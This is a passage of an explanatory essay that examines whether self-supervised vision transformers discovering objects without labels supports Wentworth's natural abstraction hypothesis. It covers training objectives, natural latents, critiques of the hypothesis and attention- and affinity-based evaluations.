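# Label-free object discovery in vision transformers as evidence about natural abstractions

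## Vision transformers and objects found without labels

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Some vision transformers group the patches of an image by object, even though they were trained on photographs without any labels for what objects are present or where they are. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the patches that cover the dog have similar internal descriptions, which differ from those of the grass patches.

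Perhaps any capable learner would find the concept "object" because the world is made up of objects. That would fit the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learners, including humans, will arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. But the networks may instead agree with humans about objects because people took and selected the training photographs and designed the training procedures. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the networks work and what goes into their training.

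### Patches, tokens and attention

The transformer was developed for language processing, where it operates on a sequence of words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied it to images with as few changes as possible, treating patches of an image the way a language model treats words. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into square patches $P$ pixels on a side, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each of these patches has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns those numbers into a vector, which is called the patch token at every layer.

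The network adds a position embedding to each patch token, a learned vector that marks where the patch sits. At the start of training, these embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout of the image, so the network has to learn from scratch which patches are neighbours. Convolutional networks, the older standard in computer vision, build that layout into every layer. Very little in a vision transformer's design favours treating adjacent parts of an image as belonging together.

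A class token, which belongs to no patch and serves as a summary of the whole image, joins the 196 patch tokens to make a sequence of 197. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the common "Base" size and 24 in "Large". Each layer has a self-attention step and a small network that processes every token separately, so patches can influence one another only through self-attention.

Self-attention computes three vectors from each token, again by learned linear maps. The query works like a search term, the key like an index entry, and the value is the content that gets passed on. For token $i$, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token $j$, scales the results, and turns them into positive weights that add up to one (the softmax function). The new token is the weighted mix of all the values:

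$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Take a patch on the dog's ear. If its query matches the keys of the muzzle and the back better than the keys of the grass, its new value is mostly a blend of dog. Repeat this over many layers and the dog patches can come to resemble one another. Nothing in the formula forces that outcome; the weights could just as well link the ear to everything brown.

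Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, and each head has its own maps. ViT-Base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so one image produces 144 tables of 197 × 197 attention weights.

Researchers look for objects in two places. One is the attention of the class token, which determines how much the image summary draws on each patch. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) found that in a model trained without labels these weights trace the outlines of foreground objects. The other place is the affinity between two patch tokens, usually the cosine of the angle between their vectors. All the affinities in an image form its Gram matrix, which here has 196 × 196 entries. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) show that in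 a recent model a patch usually has its strongest affinities with other patches of the same object, so the Gram matrix has roughly one block per object. Some methods compute affinities from the keys of the last layer instead of its final tokens.

Patch size also sets the resolution. A 16-pixel patch on the dog's edge contains both fur and grass, and no grouping of patches can split it. Cutting the same image into 8-pixel patches gives 784 patches and a finer outline, but takes much more computation.

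*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 pretrained models with probes, small classifiers trained on a frozen model's tokens to label each patch as object or background. The same probes did much worse on copies of the networks with random weights. The grouping must therefore come from training rather than architecture alone, so the training objective matters.

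### Four families of training objective

The training objective is the quantity that training optimises, and the same study sorts its models by it into four families.

In supervised classification, the network learns to pick an image's category from a fixed list, using a small classifier attached to the class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and on larger sets, up to Google's in-house JFT with 303 million images in some 18,000 categories. This relies heavily on human input, since people drew up the list and every photograph comes with a label from it. Even so, the label on the dog photograph indicates only that there is a dog somewhere in it, not which patches the dog covers.

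Image-text matching replaces the fixed list with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP by training an image network and a text network together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. In each training step, the networks turn 32,768 images and their captions into vectors, and are scored on matching each image with its own caption and none of the others. Nobody labelled these images for the purpose, but human concepts enter through the captions, which name things, and through the choice of images, which in effect samples what English speakers have words for. The researchers collected the pairs by searching for 500,000 queries, built from words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, common word pairs, article titles and the entries of WordNet, a lexical database, and took at most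 20,000 pairs per query.

Training for later members of this family puts more emphasis on individual patches. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports a training recipe that markedly improves localisation. Perception Encoder Spatial, another member, needs more caution. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the patch tokens of Perception Encoder Spatial learned to match those of a teacher model trained on object masks, which mark the pixels belonging to each object, so it would be no surprise if the model grouped patches by object.

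Masked image modelling uses neither labels nor captions, and instead trains a network to fill in missing patches of an image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) remove three quarters of the patches, so the main network of their masked autoencoder (MAE) processes only 49 of the 196. A small second network then predicts the pixels of the missing patches and is scored by its squared error on them. The high proportion matters because neighbouring patches are so alike that the network could fill a few gaps by extending lines and textures. With most of the image missing, it has to use whatever else the visible patches reveal, and a visible part of a dog is a better guide to a missing part of the dog than the lawn is. This is a plausible reason for object grouping to help, even though the training objective doesn't refer to objects.

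BEiT, by Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021), hides about 40% of the patches, in blocks. A separate network first assigns each patch one of 8,192 "visual tokens", a vocabulary of image fragments, and the model learns to predict the tokens of the hidden patches, which are coarser targets than pixels. Both MAE and BEiT trained on ImageNet photographs without the labels. MAE also needs little artificial distortion of its images. Without any cropping, its ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning fell only from 84.9% to 84.0%.

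Some models in this family still learn from captions or labels, however. EVA-02 predicts CLIP's features for the missing patches instead of their pixels, so it learns indirectly from captions. BEiT-3 trains on images and text together and then on ImageNet's labels.

Self-distillation, the method of the DINO family, sets up two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. From each photograph the procedure takes two large crops, each covering more than about half of the image, and several small ones. The teacher receives only the large crops and the student receives all of them. Each network converts its class token into a probability distribution over a long list of outputs that have no assigned meaning, and the student's loss is

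$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum p_t \log p_s$$

where $p_t$ is the teacher's distribution and $p_s$ the student's, for two different crops of the same image. The loss is low when the student, given perhaps only the dog's ear, produces the output that the teacher produced from most of the scene.

The teacher has no outside source of knowledge. Its weights are a moving average of the student's past weights, updated at each step by 0.4% or less. The two networks could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every image. Caron and colleagues prevent this by adjusting the teacher's output in two ways, one to stop any single entry from dominating and the other to stop the distribution from going flat. In this original version, the loss applies only to the class token and has no term for patches or objects. Human choices still shape the training, because the designers decided that two crops of a photograph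 should count as the same thing and that changes of colour and blur should not matter.

The later versions do include patches in the training objective. DINOv2, by Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), adds a masked term, which trains the student to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. Self-distillation and masked image modelling overlap here, and researchers classify the models differently. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) lists DINOv3 under masked image modelling, whereas the study of 25 models puts it under self-distillation.

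While developing DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues noticed that in very long training runs classification kept improving while the affinity maps became noisy and segmentation got worse. To fix this, they added Gram anchoring, which penalises the squared difference between the student's Gram matrix and that of an earlier checkpoint of the same model. This lets the tokens change as long as the similarities between them stay nearly the same. The loss uses no masks, but training now explicitly preserves the affinities, and the team identified good early checkpoints partly by their scores on benchmarks with human-drawn masks. DINOv3 is therefore weaker evidence than the original DINO that object grouping emerges without being trained for.

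The largest remaining human contribution to these models is the choice of training images. DINO trained on ImageNet without labels. For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues started from 1.2 billion web images and kept the 142 million that resembled images in curated collections, notably ImageNet. For DINOv3, automatic clustering selected 1.7 billion of 17 billion public Instagram images for balanced coverage. A second portion again came from matching images against chosen datasets, and one training batch in ten consisted only of ImageNet photographs. ImageNet, which is organised around a list of categories, therefore helped determine the training data of MAE, BEiT and all three generations of DINO. This does not teach a model what an object is, but it means the model learns from pictures that people thought worth taking and sorting.

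### Three senses of "finding objects"

Label-free object discovery means extracting object regions from a model trained without object labels or object masks. Strictly, only masked image modelling and self-distillation qualify, with the exceptions noted above. Supervised models and CLIP are useful comparisons.

A probe trained on human masks can show that a model's tokens hold information about objects, but people supplied the definition of an object at the last step. Adeli and colleagues, for instance, train a small readout on about 30,000 examples derived from human annotations. Thresholding a model's attention or clustering its patch tokens needs no such examples, and only methods like these discover objects in the strict sense.

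Researchers use "finding objects" for three different achievements. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs side by side on a lawn.

Marking the salient region means separating whatever stands out in an image from the background, so in a photo of two dogs the correct answer is both dogs together. *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (Siméoni, Puy and colleagues, 2021) does something close to this with a method called LOST. For each patch, LOST counts how many other patches have a positive similarity to it. It starts from the patch with the fewest, adds similar patches, and draws a box around the result. The starting rule relies on the assumption that an object covers less area than its background, which is an assumption about photographs and does not come from the model.

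The usual score for such methods counts a box as correct if its overlap with a human-drawn box is more than half of the area the two cover together. In their survey *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs*, Siméoni, Zablocki and colleagues (2023) note that two of the standard test sets mostly contain pictures with a single large object. On such pictures, a model that only tells foreground from background scores as well as one that tells objects apart.

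Grouping the patches of one instance is harder. The two dogs must come out as two groups, each with its own mask. High affinity between patches is not enough, because it may mean "same dog" or only "same sort of thing". Oquab and colleagues show that DINOv2 gives similar tokens to matching parts of different animals or vehicles in *different photographs*, where the patches cannot belong to one individual. LOST keeps only patches that connect to its starting point, so it relies on the gap between the dogs to separate them and has little basis for doing so if they touch. Of the three senses, this one is closest to the everyday idea of an object, and it bears most directly on whether a learner without labels has arrived at that idea.

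Naming the category means saying that both groups are dogs. A model trained without labels can't do this, but it can sort regions into clusters. Siméoni and colleagues do so by running each discovered object through the network and clustering the class tokens. The clusters have only numbers, so to score them researchers use an algorithm that pairs clusters with human categories for the best possible agreement. Cluster 17 becomes "dog" only at that point. *Scene-Centric Unsupervised Panoptic Segmentation* (2025) uses the same step for whole scenes. A good score is informative because it means that some of the model's divisions line up with human ones under the best matching, but people still supply the category names.

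Scoring whole scenes adds another human convention. *Scene-Centric Unsupervised Video Panoptic Segmentation* (2026) strictly separates "things", such as dogs and cars, from "stuff", such as grass and sky. Each thing gets its own mask, while stuff gets only a category. A model that picks out a whole lawn as one coherent region has found real structure in the picture, but this convention doesn't count the lawn as an object.

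## Stating the claim so that evidence can count against it

Whether label-free object discovery supports the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is stated. The claim that different learners arrive at the same concepts is too vague to test, because any two systems agree about something, and a defender can dismiss any disagreement by calling one of the systems too weak or too strange to count.

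### Three claims in one

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), proposed the hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) he divides it into three claims.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a small summary holds all the information that matters far away from the system. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth argues that noise and chaos wipe out nearly all the other information. After balls have bounced around in a closed box for long enough, all information about their initial state is lost except the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box.

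Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, such as trees and cars. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. The world could have good small summaries that people don't use. People could also have the same concepts as one another because their brains are similar, while a different kind of learner settles on different concepts. Evidence for one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others.

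Wentworth considers abstractability and human-compatibility to be empirical claims. He sees convergence as more mathematical and hopes for theorems about which learners will find which abstractions in which environments, with experiments to show which theorems to look for. His plan was to simulate a realistic system in detail, calculate what information survives at a distance, and check whether it is small and whether people recognise it. He would then train learners on the simulation and look for the same information inside them. He wanted this work to lead to an "abstraction thermometer", which would measure the abstractions in any environment without relying on human opinion.

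Studies of label-free object discovery have no independent measure of which abstractions are natural. They compare a model's groups with masks that people drew, so they test human-compatibility and convergence at the same time. If a model's groups don't match the masks, the concept behind the masks may be peculiar to humans, or the model may have missed a natural concept, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

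*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence* (2021), a summary on the forum LessWrong, adds a distinction that it credits to John Maxwell. In the "unique" version of the hypothesis, there is one definitive set of abstractions, and humans and AI systems will converge on it. In the "useful" version, the set of good abstractions is small enough that an AI system that learns many of them will probably learn ours too. Polynesian sailors developed navigational concepts that modern sailors would struggle to follow. This is a problem for the unique version, but in the useful version both groups may have drawn different abstractions from the same set to suit their tools and needs.

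### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell have since formalized the idea, most fully in *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent is a variable that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. For example, a doctor who explains a fever and a cough by an infection is using the infection as a latent. A latent is natural relative to observed parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$ if it meets two conditions.

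Mediation requires the parts to be independent of one another once the latent $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P[X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda] = \prod_j P[X_j \mid \Lambda]$$

In other words, the latent accounts for everything the parts have in common. Redundancy requires that the latent be recoverable from the parts even when some are missing, and it comes in two strengths. In the weaker one, dropping any single part loses almost no information about the latent. In the stronger one, each part is enough on its own, which means that the uncertainty about the latent given any one part is at most some small $\epsilon$:

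$$H(\Lambda \mid X_j) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } j$$

Here $H$ is entropy in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Wentworth and Lorell used the weaker condition in their earlier posts. They explain in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* that they moved to the stronger one because the weaker gives poor numerical guarantees.

Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium. Widely separated chunks of the gas are independent given the temperature, and a thermometer in any one chunk gives the temperature of all of them. The wooden chair they analyse in *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal guide, is closer to the present subject because it is a rigid object. Anyone who knows the chair's shape, and the position and orientation of one part, knows roughly where all the other parts are, and the small vibrations that remain are more or less independent.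 Position and orientation are therefore natural over the parts of the chair at any one moment, and its shape is natural over time. On their account, these two latents make it useful to think of the chair as a single thing.

This account of an object depends on movement, so a model trained on still images can't learn that the legs of a chair travel with the seat. It has to rely on static cues that correlate with being one object, such as shared colour and texture, continuous outlines and parts that often appear together. The formal case for objects is thus weaker for still-image models than for an infant watching someone move a chair, although these cues may be good enough.

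Natural latents don't always exist. If you flip a coin of unknown bias three times, the flips are independent given the bias, but nobody can work out the bias from one or two flips. Wentworth and Lorell show that no other variable both makes the flips independent and can be worked out from one or two of them. With a thousand flips, either half gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias becomes a natural latent over the two halves. The same happens with patches of an image.

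### Four patches and one colour

Suppose an object covers four patches and is either red or blue, with equal probability. Each patch shows the object's colour, but shadow or glare makes it show the wrong one 10% of the time, independently of the other patches. Each patch also has its own texture, unrelated to the rest of the object.

The colour satisfies mediation. Two patches of the same object agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), compared with 50% for unrelated patches, so one patch is informative about another. But once you know the colour, the second patch adds no information about the first. If the object is red, patch 1 reads red 90% of the time whatever patch 2 reads.

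It also satisfies the weaker form of redundancy. Drop one patch and take a majority vote of the other three. The vote is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

That is an error rate of 2.8%. A vote of all four patches, with a coin toss to settle ties, also errs 2.8% of the time, so the fourth patch doesn't make the vote more accurate. It does reduce the uncertainty about the colour, which is 1 bit before looking at any patch, 0.14 bits after three patches and 0.08 bits after four.

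The texture of patch 1 fails because the other three patches carry no information about it, so dropping patch 1 loses it completely. A learner could keep a summary of both the colour and that texture and still satisfy mediation, but the texture would not help predict the rest of the object. A summary without the colour would fail mediation. Only the colour by itself meets both conditions.

The fur is excluded from the natural latent only because it is private to each patch. If all four patches had the same fur, it would be as redundant as the colour and would belong in the latent too. Under the hypothesis, the natural latent contains whatever the parts share, whether shape or texture.

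The stronger form of redundancy is harder to satisfy. A single patch gets the colour wrong 10% of the time and leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, almost half the initial amount. Wentworth and Lorell's usual remedy is to group patches into larger parts, but pairs don't help. The two patches in a pair disagree 18% of the time, which leaves the observer to guess, so the overall error is still 10%. If an object covers 30 patches, though, it can be split into two halves of 15, and a majority vote within either half is wrong only about once in 30,000 cases. Large objects can therefore have natural latents in the strong sense where small ones don't.

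This matters because of a theorem by Wentworth and Lorell. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world and agree on how to divide it into those parts. If each has a latent that satisfies mediation, and Alice's also satisfies redundancy, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he has chosen. Anything the two parts share has to pass through Bob's latent, because otherwise the parts would still be correlated after conditioning on it. Alice's latent is recoverable from either part alone, so the parts share it, and Bob's latent must contain it.

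The converse also holds. Bob could use the whole of either part as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if hers can be recovered from each part separately, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two hold the same information.

The guarantee weakens gradually as the conditions fail. With an error of $\epsilon_{med}$ on mediation and $\epsilon_{red}$ on redundancy, Alice's latent has at most $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty given Bob's. In the toy example, the bound for two single patches is 0.94 bits out of a maximum of 1, which is almost no guarantee. For two halves of 15 patches each, the bound is less than a thousandth of a bit.

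### What the hypothesis predicts for vision models

The theorem doesn't apply directly to vision transformers. It concerns agents that assign the same probabilities to the same observations, and neither DINO nor CLIP assigns probabilities to images. MAE comes closest, but it produces a single best guess at the hidden pixels rather than a distribution. The theorem also shows only that natural latents would be translatable between learners, not that learners will have them. Wentworth and Lorell note that this convergence was not the main focus of the paper, and they offer two informal arguments for it. One is that a system that has to predict some observations from others through a narrow channel should tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary. The other is that a system whose conclusions must not depend on any single input should tend to track whatever is redundant.

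Both arguments fit the training objectives fairly well. The first fits masked autoencoders. In the toy example, a masked autoencoder that guesses the hidden fourth patch's reported colour from the other three patches will be right 87.8% of the time, against 90% for someone who knows the true colour. The textures of the visible patches don't help it. The second argument fits self-distillation, because rewarding agreement between crops comes close to putting the redundancy condition in the loss.

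That closeness also makes it unsurprising that DINO models favour redundant information. But nobody decided that the information surviving a crop would trace the outline of a dog, and this is the fact that bears on abstractability.

With these arguments added, the hypothesis makes several predictions about vision models.

1. Abstractability is a prediction about images rather than networks. Distant patches of one object should have something small in common, and once that is known, further detail about one patch should be of little use for predicting another. It would count against the claim if predictions of a hidden patch on the dog's tail kept improving as a model took in more and more fine detail from its head. Distant patches make a better test than neighbours, which may match simply because one shadow falls on both. The test should also use pixels. Self-attention copies information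 between patch tokens, so the tokens of a trained network can be redundant even where the image is not.

2. An object should survive the loss of its parts. If someone covers a moderate part of the dog, the model should still group the remaining patches together. A grouping that collapses when one telltale patch, such as the face, is missing would depend on a cue rather than on a redundant summary.

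3. Human-compatibility implies that a model's groups should match human objects where easy cues point the other way, for example when a black-and-white dog stands against a white wall. Groups that are stable and reproducible but cut across the objects people recognise would count against it. A model that only ever groups by colour and nearness would give it no support, since colour and nearness are available to any learner.

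4. Names should be cheap to attach. A one-megabyte image can take $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ values, so there are $2^{2^{8{,}000{,}000}}$ possible ways to sort such images into "dog" and "not dog". Children nevertheless learn the word from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell infer in *Natural Latents: The Concepts* that nearly all the work of finding the category must happen without labels. If that is right, a good label-free model should need only a few labelled examples to match human categories, and a need for many thousands would be a bad sign.

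5. Convergence implies that models with different objectives, architectures and data should arrive at the same groups, and that they should do so more closely as they become more capable. Two equally capable, general-purpose models with incompatible groupings would be strong evidence against it.

6. Where models do disagree, their groups should be recognisable alternatives, such as the ear, the dog, or both dogs. Wentworth expects the set of natural abstractions to be discrete. Boundaries that slide gradually as the training settings change, taking in a little more grass each time, would count against that.

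The hypothesis gives less reason to expect a model to tell two dogs apart. Wentworth and Lorell find natural latents for dogs at two levels. "Is this a dog?" is natural over the many features of one animal, and the general properties of dogs are natural over large groups of dogs. The patches of two dogs on a lawn share what is common to dogs, while the patches of one dog also share that animal's coat, pose and lighting. A model that merges the two dogs has arguably found a natural abstraction, though a coarser one than the annotator intended. The theory has no preferred level, so failure to separate instances is weaker evidence against it than it may seem, and success would show more than the theory requires.

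If classification is a fair measure of capability, the decline in segmentation during DINOv3's long training runs already counts against the fifth prediction. A defender could reply that the tokens still contained the object information but their cosine similarities no longer reflected it, or that classification is too narrow a measure. Both replies are reasonable, but if a defender can always make them, no result could count against the prediction.

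The 2021 summary also leaves room to explain away contrary evidence. It discusses a finding that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape when they classify images, which seems to show that they learned an abstraction unlike ours. The summary attributes this to training on still images and to a "valley of confused abstractions", a middle range of ability in which models haven't yet reached the human concepts. That may be correct, but to keep the hypothesis testable, researchers have to decide which models count as capable by some measure other than whether they group things the way people do, preferably before looking at the groupings.

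### Different cameras, different goals

Alfred Harwood thinks that learners form the same abstractions almost entirely because the learners are similar. In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) he imagines two systems that explore the same world with the same goals, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera. Only the first forms the concept "blue". Hardly anyone would think this refutes the hypothesis, because the difference obviously comes from the cameras. Harwood concludes that the hypothesis must tacitly require learners to have similar senses.

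He adds further requirements in the same way. Someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one, so the systems need similar environments. For the remaining two requirements he uses a game on a grid of 6 × 6 pixels. A player moves a cursor to flip pixels between black and white, and scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program with unlimited memory can store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, but a program under pressure to be short will use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", so the systems need similar constraints. A second player who scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central 4 × 4 square will form the concepts "rim" and "middle" instead, so the systems need similar goals as well.

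Harwood says that all these conditions together bring the hypothesis close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", on which systems converge if they are the same in every respect. For any abstraction someone proposes, he offers to construct a system that lacks it.

Wentworth replied in the comments and conceded only part of this. He agrees that systems need to share most of their environment. He argues that they don't need similar senses, but that the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, yet found both concepts useful once their science had advanced far enough. He says systems don't need similar constraints and goals either, and that a lack of convergence across different goals is one result that would falsify the hypothesis. However, the goals must reward fairly general capabilities, and the systems must actually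 acquire them. Weaker or narrower systems will use only some of the natural abstractions, and they are more likely to use the same ones if their senses and goals are similar. A system can in principle do without natural abstractions, but it would need an exorbitant amount of computation or data.

The camera example counts against a simple reading of convergence, on which every learner in the same world ends up with the same concepts, but not against the formal version. The theorem assumes that the two learners make the same predictions about the same observations, and here their observations differ. If the red and blue of the toy example come out as the same shade of grey, each patch gives the black-and-white camera no information about the colour, so there is no colour latent for that learner to recover.

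The pixel game is weaker evidence against Wentworth's claim than it seems. Each round starts from a random configuration, and if the pixels are independent, none is informative about any other, so the only natural latent over them is an empty one. The concept "top half" comes from the scoring rule, not the grid. One commenter made the related point that if both players shared a board, each would have to predict the other's moves and so would have reason to learn the other's concepts. The game does show that a narrow goal can produce concepts the environment doesn't supply. This counts against convergence for narrow learners, but Wentworth had already restricted his claim to general ones.

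Harwood's objection is more troublesome for vision transformers than either example suggests. The models in the previous section all learned from ordinary colour photographs, mostly the kind people put on the web, and all use much the same architecture. They meet most of Harwood's conditions for agreement, so he would expect them to agree about objects. Wentworth would too, so their agreement does little to decide between the two views. Disagreement would have counted more against Wentworth's view. The informative comparisons are between learners that differ in the respects Harwood lists. The easiest of these to vary is the training objective, which plays the role of the goal.

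Harwood also reports a suggestion by Alex Altair, another researcher, that would make the dispute quantitative. Perhaps small changes in a system's goals change its abstractions only slightly, and large changes in its abstractions require enormously different goals. Testing this claim about the stability of abstractions would require measures of the distance between goals and between sets of concepts, and Harwood had not found any work that supplied them.

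### Gaps in the theory

*Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023), by three researchers who checked their understanding of the programme with Wentworth, is more sympathetic and in some ways more damaging. It separates two hypotheses that people often conflate. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that redundant or conserved information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. Either could be true without the other. Models could agree about objects for reasons unrelated to redundancy, and redundancy could describe the world well even if few learners exploit it.

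The mathematics supports universality less than it may appear to. The reviewers point out that no theorem implied that learners would converge, showed that natural abstractions are discrete, or showed that the summaries are small. Discreteness is a substantial assumption. A gear's rotation speed and temperature are both redundant, but so is any weighted sum of the two, and the definitions don't pick out the pair that people use. Wentworth largely agreed, and admitted that he had been overexcited when he described abstractability as basically proven. The 2025 paper doesn't fill these gaps. The criticism applies to convergence, and particularly to the sixth prediction, which rests on Wentworth's expectation rather than on a proof.

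The reviewers also objected that the theorems of the time described infinite limits, such as the information that survives at unlimited distance, whereas useful concepts apply at intermediate scales. For example, a gear's speed matters across a room but not in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this objection too. The theory has since improved on this point, because the 2025 results hold for a finite number of parts and include explicit error terms, as the calculation for two halves of 15 patches illustrates.

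How to choose the parts is still disputed. Natural latents are always relative to some division of the world, and redundancy can vanish under a different one. The reviewers give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Their positions share information, but their centre of mass and the distance between them don't. Similarly, if two patches of the toy object are described by the average and the difference of their colour readings, only the average is informative about the colour, so the colour can no longer be recovered from each part of the description.

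Wentworth's answer is that physics is local, which strongly favours dividing the world into small neighbouring regions. An agent's senses also receive the world in roughly this way. The reviewers were tentatively sceptical, because physicists often use centres of mass. For photographs, Wentworth's answer seems good enough, because a retina and a vision transformer both take in an image region by region. But an engineer chose the transformer's regions, so the division into regions is one more thing the learners share by design.

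The reviewers also worried that almost two years after Wentworth announced his project there had been no major experiments, although he regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical. He replied that he had run simple checks on small networks trained to read handwritten digits, and that he wanted to find the right formulation before producing results that would persuade outsiders. The reviewers judged the existing studies of other networks to be mixed. Different image networks often learn similar features, but some features appear in only one network, and networks trained on the same algebra task can learn different representations even with the same architecture and order of training data.

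Their objection about representation matters most for interpreting object discovery. All the theorems are about information, and information can be present in a form that nobody can use. A strong cipher, for example, preserves every bit of a message but makes it unreadable in practice. Two learners could therefore satisfy the formal definition of agreement while holding the same information about objects in forms that no feasible method could translate into each other. Wentworth called this problem the main thing he was working on at the time. The 2025 result still guarantees only that one latent is a function of the other, with no limit on how hard that function is to compute.

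Finding information about objects in a vision model proves very little. The raw pixels already determine where a dog is in an image, since a person can find it by looking at them, and a large enough classifier could extract it from almost any encoding of the image. For convergence to count as evidence of natural abstractions, a simple method, such as measuring the similarity between two patch tokens or training a small linear probe, has to find the objects in the model's representations, and the same method has to do much worse on the raw pixels or on an untrained network.

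## Checking that object structure is in the model

The first evidence that label-free vision transformers find objects came from attention maps. In 2021, Caron and colleagues coloured each patch of a photograph by its weight in the class token's attention in the last layer of DINO, and the maps showed the outlines of objects. Different heads often highlighted different things, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes.

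They also scored the maps against human-drawn masks from PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of everyday photographs. For each photograph, they made a mask from the most heavily weighted patches that together held 60% of the total attention, and measured its Jaccard similarity to the human-drawn mask. Jaccard similarity is the area two masks share as a percentage of the area they cover together. A small DINO model with 16-pixel patches scored 45.9. The same architecture scored 27.3 when trained on ImageNet labels, and 22.0 with random weights.

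The random network's score is the right baseline. Its masks are more or less arbitrary, but many objects in these photographs are large enough for an arbitrary mask to overlap with them. Training with labels raised the score about 5 points above that baseline, and training with DINO raised it about 24.

The result depends on the head and the layer. Caron and colleagues scored the best head of each model, but finding that head takes human masks, so someone without masks would not know which map to trust. They also looked only at the last layer. *Teaching Matters* (2022) applied the same 60% rule at every layer and found that MAE, BEiT and MoCo (another label-free method) gave maps about as good as DINO's. CLIP and a supervised model did much worse in late layers but came closer in the early and middle ones. So DINO is not the only model whose maps outline objects, and the supervised model's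 low score in 2021 was probably due in part to the choice of layer.

### From the class token to pairs of patches

The maps also contain stray bright spots in the background. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, trace these to DINO's loss, which rewards only a good summary of the whole image. The texture of a lawn can help with that summary as much as the dog can. They argue that the information about objects is in the relations between patches, and that the class token dilutes it.

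They therefore ignored the class token. For every head in every layer, they made three tables of how similar each patch is to every other patch, one each from the queries, keys and values, and averaged them. Using 4,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with human-drawn masks, they then grouped the heads into five clusters by how similar their averaged tables were. They kept the cluster with the most final-layer heads, following earlier work in assuming that the final layer locates objects best. Four of the 12 final-layer heads mostly fell outside that cluster, while many heads from layers 8 to 10 fell inside it.

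Rawlekar and colleagues tested the selected heads with TokenCut, a method that treats patches as points in a network and cuts the network into two parts. TokenCut normally uses the keys of all final-layer heads. With DINOv3 it drew a correct box around an object in 26.0% of the photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007. Dropping the unhelpful final-layer heads raised this to 27.5%, and adding the selected heads from earlier layers raised it to 30.8%, so most of the gain came from layers that earlier methods had ignored. For DINOv2 the full selection raised the score from 16.2% to 25.7%. Even with the full selection, the box was wrong in more than two thirds of the photographs for both models. The method also separates only foreground from background, and Rawlekar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't divide the foreground into individual objects.

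### Affinity and the ROC test

A simpler measure leaves the heads out and uses the affinities between patch tokens. For patches $i$ and $j$ with tokens $x_i$ and $x_j$, the affinity is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two tokens is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) had already reported that affinities follow objects. To measure how closely they do, Adeli and colleagues used an ROC analysis, a standard way of judging how well a score separates two groups.

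Suppose we compare one patch on a dog with 100 other patches of the same picture, 20 on the dog and 80 off it, and count those whose affinity with the first patch is above a chosen threshold. If 16 of the 20 dog patches pass, the true positive rate is 16/20 = 0.80. If 8 of the 80 patches off the dog also pass, the false positive rate is 8/80 = 0.10. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold.

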